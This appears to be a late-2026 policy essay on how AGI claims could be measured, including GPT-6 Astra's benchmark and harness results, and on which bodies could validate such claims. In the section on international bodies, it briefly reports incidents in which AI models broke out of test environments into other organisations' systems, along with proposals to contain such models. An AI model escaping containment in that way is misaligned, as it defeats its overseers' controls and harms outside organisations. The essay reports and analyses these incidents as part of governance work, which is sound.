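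Brockman's claim was a personal belief about roughly when AGI arrived, and he declined to make it a company declaration. Huang made a factual claim about a product his company had supplied chips for but had not built. The Next Web took Brockman to be using the "generally smarter than humans" definition, though he did not say so. The claims did not trigger any procedure, whereas Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's own rules had already slowed its release.

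### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each ability is split into smaller ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4%), deduction (2%), understanding what other people know (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%).

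| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

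GPT-5's zero for memory storage means that it could not stably learn new things from experience. In one sample question, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel that the user showed it the day before.

The paper's website still listed only these two scores in August 2026, shortly before Astra came out. Astra's other results suggest where it might gain. Its most famous improvement is in mathematics, which would add nothing to the score because GPT-5 already had full marks. The 43 points GPT-5 missed are mostly in memory, vision and speed. Four of them depend on not making things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would probably still lose marks there.

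Memory storage is harder to score. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, and an examiner might count this as memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to measure the underlying ability, not workarounds for its absence. Astra probably scores above 57% and below 100%, and only a proper test could narrow that range.

A total can also hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no ability to store memories would score 90%, yet it would be a strange employee, since it would have to learn its job again every morning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages that penalise such gaps. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the marks for the ten abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

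AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. With p = ½ GPT-5 gets about 49%. As p approaches 0 the score approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together, so a single zero makes it zero. A system needs full marks everywhere to reach 100% whatever the value of p, but the choice of p would matter a great deal to a protocol with duties that begin at, say, 80%.

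### Google DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with an idealised educated adult. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed comparing it with a large sample of real people (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

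The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system many private tasks for each faculty. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same access to tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

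In an invented example, a system beats 990 of 1,000 people at reasoning but only 300 at learning, which puts it at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for learning. Burnell and colleagues would say that it has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, they write, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do. They don't name a score at which a system becomes AGI, so anyone drafting a trigger would have to choose one.

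The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real one. Some of the tests needed for a real profile did not exist, and the gaps were large for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced Google's public contest to fill these gaps on 17 March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Astra's published benchmarks cannot be turned into a DeepMind profile because most have no comparable human sample and few isolate a single faculty.

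Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. They admit that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Six months later, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 made this a practical problem.

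### One model with two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a series of moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, just as efficiently.

The ARC Prize Foundation scores ARC-AGI-3 on the number of actions taken as well as on levels completed. It tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone who finishes a level with unnecessary actions loses marks, so although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average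 human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each action, though the model can still see its earlier moves and the notes it wrote. For example, a model might work out on turn 40 that a red tile opens a door and plan its next five moves. If it did not write down the rule about the red tile, it has to work it out again on turn 41. In the version that OpenAI examined in July 2026, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

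The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, so on turn 41 the model continues with its plan. When the conversation gets too long, the model works from a condensed version, a process called compaction. The adapter gives the model no extra information about the rules of the game.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses on games that it does not fully publish, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

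| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
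| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best result for one harness, and they come from different effort settings. The choice of harness made the least difference at maximum effort, but the gap there was still 35.9 percentage points. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

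OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI had shown in July that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so some of the apparent leap from Sol to Astra came from the software.

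Results with the adapter probably give a better comparison between Astra and people, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, which Astra is far from doing.

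ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" on the basis of either score, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real work often has neither. They test how a player learns an unfamiliar game, and provide little evidence of whether it can comfort a patient or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

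Nvidia's result with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, is another reason not to treat a full score as proof of AGI. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took the model from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. If a perfect result made a system AGI, Claude Opus 5 in that harness would also qualify.

### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has suggested testing an AI by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915. Practice on puzzles would not help an AI pass this test.

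Astra cannot take this test, because it has learned general relativity from its training data. A developer would have to train a new model on books and papers from before 1911, without any later editions or commentary. The result would be evidence about the training method more than about any product on sale. There may also be too little digitised text from that period to train a model of Astra's size.

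The closest evidence from Astra is in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. This is original work, but it improves a known bound and was done with the whole modern literature available, whereas Einstein had to replace an accepted theory of gravity. The test is also far too strict for a definition based on ordinary human ability, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it. Passing it would be a better sign that AI had gone well beyond AGI in science.

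### The AGI Society's review and the independent results

The AGI Society, a group of longtime AGI researchers, published its review on 10 September. It compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The society did not test Astra itself.

The AGI Society's comparison table lists each test, what it evaluates and what Astra has achieved on it. For the Imitation Game, and for the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something its designers cannot account for, the entry reads "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the evidence comes from older models. The Society also considered Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people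 are paid for. It concluded that Astra's results are evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, that nobody has tested Astra on others, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The review notes that a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in the same week, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are therefore crediting Astra with the internal model's work.

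Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two, according to Business Today.

According to OpenAI's launch post, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The post also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calling the moment the "end of one era, start of another". The score is impressive, but mathematics is only one of the ten abilities on the Hendrycks list, and GPT-5 already had full marks for it on much easier questions.

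Artificial Analysis found a much smaller advance. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, three points behind Fable 5.1. Astra improved at long knowledge-work tasks but fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

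The drop on workplace tasks weakens the case for AGI under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. It doesn't settle the matter, because the ranking compares models with each other, not with workers. Live Science treats the independent results as contradicting OpenAI's, but both could be right. OpenAI's own launch table includes the nearly flat result on the Intelligence Index, with 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. Astra got much better at some things and slightly worse at others, an example of "jagged" abilities.

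Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had also changed five of its published figures after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the final version gave 99.9%. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, for maximum and high effort. OpenAI states in its post that it reports the highest score at any effort, so it may just have switched to the better run.

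Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the practice "benchmaxxing", repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more forgiving, saying scores often shift in the last hours before a release. Either way, a protocol triggered by a score should fix the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts before anyone runs the test.

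### The case that AGI had already arrived

Some academics thought in 2026 that the sceptics' view was out of date. In February 2026, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics. The comment, subtitled "The evidence is clear", concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

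They argue that we should judge machines as we judge each other, from a growing body of evidence about what they can do, without requiring them to pass one decisive test or be experts in everything. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which general intelligence does not require because few people ever achieve it. They say leading language models had met the first two levels, seven months before Astra.

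This argument is strong against anyone who keeps raising the standard for AGI, but weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, who require only what a well-educated adult can do. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a person with that result would need constant care. A model can win olympiad medals without this ability, so the levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use may not reveal its absence.

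Another objection, that people and language models shouldn't be compared by their outputs, seems less convincing. The reasoning is that our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon, while engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting text. But this would also apply to a machine that outperformed people at everything, and a safety protocol has to be concerned with what a system can do.

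Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI even earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, Astra is a much better AGI than its predecessors, but not the first. Joscha Bach, another longstanding AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself.

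Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang's conclusion but says his post is more like marketing than measurement. The consultancy published its criteria in August 2025, so it could not have chosen them to fit Astra. The criteria are the abilities to build tools, learn and collaborate. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver, and Forrester counts this as building tools. Forrester thinks Astra learns within a session but forgets afterwards, and collaborates unreliably.

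This meets Forrester's lowest grade, "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision. Most people would not call such a system general, and it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter because it lacks autonomy. But Forrester has a point about Marcus, who helped write a definition based on an ordinary educated adult, then judged Astra by a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries.

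Aguilera Briones (2026) had predicted this kind of stalemate in June, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The preprint sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, and applies each type to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a profile of human abilities or on efficient learning did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is only illustrative. The finding about efficient learning has since weakened, because Astra, with the Provider Adapter, learned the ARC games more efficiently than most people.

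### What happened next

OpenAI did not formally declare AGI in the days after Brockman's remarks, and Altman shared Pachocki's call for caution. Later in September the company abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns unrelated to whether the model was AGI.

ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both harnesses and is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Within days of the launch, Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index with more private questions. According to Forrester, leading models had scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 six months before Astra. A treaty that had named ARC-AGI-3 as its trigger that spring would have needed a new test by the autumn.

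## Who should validate a claim of AGI

When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, nobody had the job of deciding whether he was right. Many organisations already test AI systems, and in the second half of 2026 company heads, scientists and governments proposed several more. A protocol could give the job to one of these organisations or to several jointly.

A good validator needs access to the model, the competence to test it, and independence from anyone who would gain from a particular answer. Rival states also have to accept the finding, because a government that distrusts it will probably carry on as before.

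Access to a model can be hard to get. Anyone can question a model once it is on sale, but a developer might never sell it and use it only for research on the next one. Such a model would be the most important kind for a protocol to catch, but most of the candidate validators would never see it.

### Rival developers

The people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they also reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models, then dropped it for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for an investors' website and relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so this is weak evidence of what happened.

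Ehsan describes real obstacles to testing between rivals. A rival with privileged access to a model learns its weaknesses and how its safeguards work, which companies normally protect as trade secrets. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar idea, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A company that agrees to such tests therefore helps create evidence against itself, which it can avoid by refusing. Ehsan concludes that testing between rivals almost certainly cannot stay voluntary.

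A rival company would be a poor judge of whether a developer has built AGI. It would have a reason to deny the claim, unless confirming it would halt the developer's training, in which case it would have a reason to confirm it. Companies that regularly test each other might also prefer to be lenient. Rivals would be more useful for challenging a validator's finding than for making one, since they know which tricks to look for.

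### Independent evaluators

METR, a non-profit research group in California, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It has also investigated one of the 2026 incidents. ARC Prize, another non-profit, runs the puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores. Neither group can require a developer to hand over a model.

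Dependence on developers can affect publication too. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed these terms in the report. It says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models.

METR and ARC Prize are both competent within a narrow range, but neither could judge general ability alone. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields, while ARC Prize tests how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize passed an informal test of independence in September 2026 when it declined to call Astra AGI, even though doing so could have drawn enormous attention to its benchmark.

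In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators might notice a research-only model because they would not have to wait for a release. But they may come to think like the staff around them, a risk that has long worried bank regulators whose examiners work inside large banks. An outside organisation could reduce this risk by paying the evaluators and moving them between companies every year or two. The promise covers only the companies that made it, and they can withdraw it.

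### Government institutes

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Public funding protects it from commercial pressure, but it tests models by arrangement with their developers. In September 2026 it learned that these arrangements also depended on the US government.

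Anthropic gave American testers early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September, but did not give it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had shared the model with no organisation outside the United States. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, and the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. An American official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

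On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the reversal the next day. He was confident that AISI would test the latest models, but added that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

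The block lasted only weeks, and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September claims, before its release. AISI is not known to have said whether Astra was AGI. Nobody had questioned the institute's competence or its independence from the companies, but it lost access because a foreign government wanted to go first. A government would probably want that even more if it thought one of its companies had built AGI.

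Foreign governments know that ministers can change the purpose of a government institute. The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it a new emphasis on competitiveness and national security.

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, with "significant penalties" for refusal. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or a threshold for which models would be covered. It is also unclear whether the power would extend to a model used only for research and hosted overseas. A country can threaten to keep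 a company out of its market, but that threat has less force over a model the company does not plan to sell.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

The most detailed plan for a new validator is the Standards Body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The body would choose and update a set of benchmarks. A model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary until the assessments had been shown to work. After that, according to Fortune (2026), the system could become mandatory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

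The AI industry would pay for the FINRA-style body Hassabis proposes, including its computing power and expert staff. Hindustan Times reports that its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with US agencies and laboratories on national security. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

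Hassabis modelled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that regulates American brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) notes that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The AI body would be weaker, at least at first, because membership would be voluntary. It could not fine developers or bar them from the business, and a developer who disliked its findings could leave.

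Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and on 15 September OpenAI said that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they reportedly planned to set up their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but it does not appear to have started by early December.

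The body could fairly easily rule on AGI, although Hassabis did not ask it to. It would already be setting thresholds on benchmarks and could add a higher one. Its funding is a bigger problem, because if three companies design and pay for the body, outsiders will doubt any finding that suits all three. The review also begins with a planned release, so the body would miss a research-only model.

### Auditors under the White House accord

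In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that commits them to voluntary safety measures. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor might start work a month before those standards are in place. They will aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by the same date.

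A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the AI accord needs rules for auditors, because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the history of accounting supports him. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved its accounts, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord is not known to provide for anything similar.

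The White House and some AI companies also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", apparently as part of the same effort. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to government control.

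Auditors are good at checking whether a company follows its procedures, but an ordinary audit firm probably lacks the skill to decide whether a model can learn as flexibly as a person. Auditors could still support a panel of scientists by confirming that the model on the test computers is the one the company uses, and that nobody has left bad results out of the file. They could also search the records of computing time for signs of a large model that the company never mentioned. They would have the best chance of anyone hired under the accord of finding a research-only model, provided the contract allowed them to look.

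### Bodies at the United Nations

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is mandated to publish an annual report analysing existing research. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and many US allies voted in favour. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel.

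The panel has wide support and real expertise, but its mandate does not cover testing models, and it cannot require a developer to supply one. If somebody claimed to have built AGI, the panel could assess whatever the developer and outside testers had published. Such an assessment would have been useful in September 2026, when people who cited Astra's scores often did not mention the harness. An annual report would normally arrive far too late, so the panel would need permission to publish a short opinion within weeks.

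The Council of Presidents, a group of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, convened an expert panel on AGI. The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), recommends a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early, and an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. It also recommends a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements, and a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

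The observatory would suit a post-detection protocol well, since it would already be watching when a claim arrived. Certification is less suitable because a certificate would show buyers that a system was secure, and a system could be AGI without being secure. The convention could give validators the legal right of access that no current candidate has. But these are recommendations from experts, and states have not acted on the central one. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was still asking governments to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted it to have independent oversight and to be ready in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

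On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in a letter for another kind of international body. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists thought should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and said voluntary commitments were not enough. The letter followed a series of incidents in which models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to CNA.

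The scientists did not ask for their body to judge claims of AGI. But inspectors who check that a model is properly contained would have to know it exists, so they would be well placed to alert a validator.

### How the candidates compare

On a rough reading of the evidence, none of the candidates does well on all four tests:

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Acceptance by rival states |
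|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Whatever they can negotiate | High | Poor | Poor |
| METR and ARC Prize | By invitation, or after release | High in a narrow range | Fairly good | Uncertain |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the best | Depends on who does the job | Good at first, then at risk | Uncertain |
| UK AI Security Institute | By arrangement, if Washington does not object | High | Good towards companies, weaker towards governments | Moderate |
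| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 days before release | Potentially high | Weak while developers fund it | Poor outside US allies |
| Auditors under the accord | Whatever the contract allows | Good on records, unproven on abilities | Weak, since the client pays | Poor |
| UN scientific panel | Published evidence only | High, but it does no testing | Good | The widest, but the US objects |
| The scientists' proposed body | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably good | Untested |

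Lack of access is the most common weakness, and a law could fix it. Acceptance is harder to secure, because the bodies most likely to gain access to an American laboratory are those that other powers have most reason to distrust. No entry in the last column is based on an actual case, since no validator has yet announced a finding that a government wanted to reject.

### Experts or elected governments

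*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president would be especially tempted to interfere with a finding of AGI, and could press officials to confirm it as a national triumph before an election or to deny it because it might frighten voters. Scientists at an independent body would have less to gain from either answer.

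The best argument for having governments validate a claim of AGI is that a finding may shut down a company's most valuable project, and voters can remove a government that gets this wrong but not a professor. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at a UN summit in November that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

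Those who want experts to validate a claim of AGI and those who want governments to do it could both get most of what they want if experts decided what a system can do and governments decided what should follow. The international rules on epidemics divide the work roughly this way. If a protocol makes the consequences automatic, however, the experts effectively decide both. Automatic duties are still useful because they leave less time for lobbying, but governments would have to exercise their control earlier, when they agree to the rules.

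### A US-led body or a universal one

According to Axios, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Many of the leading developers are American companies, so US law applies to their offices, staff and computers, while UN inspectors would need the US government's permission to enter their premises. A national body could also start within months. The Trump administration objects to a universal body on principle. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the General Assembly that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence. Trump told the same assembly in September that his country would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

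The strongest reply comes from the British case. If Washington could cut off a close ally's institute for weeks, Beijing has no reason to rely on what an American body chooses to report. Beijing might suspect that the body was hiding a real AGI or announcing a false one to scare competitors. An American validator would also have no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, so it could not check a Chinese claim of AGI, which is the claim that would worry Washington most.

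Other leaders have taken positions in between. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to build their own capacity to audit models, and argued that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before selling in a market. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier AI (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

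Common measures might be the easiest of these to agree on, because no government would have to admit foreign inspectors. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same tests on their own companies' models and exchange the results. Each would still have to trust that the other had tested its country's best model and reported honestly, so this would work much better for a developer that wants to prove its claim than for one that wants to hide its system.

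### One verdict or several

A single validator gives a clear answer on a definite date, which a treaty needs if its duties begin on that date. With several validators, a developer could advertise the finding it liked and ignore the others. But a single panel can make a mistake or come under pressure with nobody in a position to notice. Three centres separately calculated the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, so a false figure of 1% from one of them would have stood out.

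A protocol can use several validators and still produce one answer if it fixes a rule for combining their findings. Suppose three validators test a model that is not AGI, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming that it is. (These percentages are invented, and assume that the validators' errors are independent.) If one confirmation is enough, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

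If two must agree, it falls to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Requiring more confirmations makes it more likely that a real AGI will be missed. If a model is AGI and each of three validators independently has a 20% chance of failing to recognise it, a rule that requires one confirmation misses it only when all three fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. A rule that requires two confirmations misses it 10.4% of the time.

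The best rule therefore depends on what the finding is for. One confirmation could be enough to start modest precautions, such as tighter security around the model, while a public announcement could wait for two. The figures would be much worse if the validators shared a source of error, such as a doctored copy of the model or the same adviser. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, signed the October letter and served on the panel behind the 2025 AGI report. He is an obvious choice for each, but three bodies that all relied on him would give a protocol less protection than three independent ones.

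### Whether to ask about AGI at all

Most of the 2026 proposals avoid the question. Hassabis wanted tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, and the 400 scientists focused on systems capable of cyberattacks. Amodei told the Security Council that states could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

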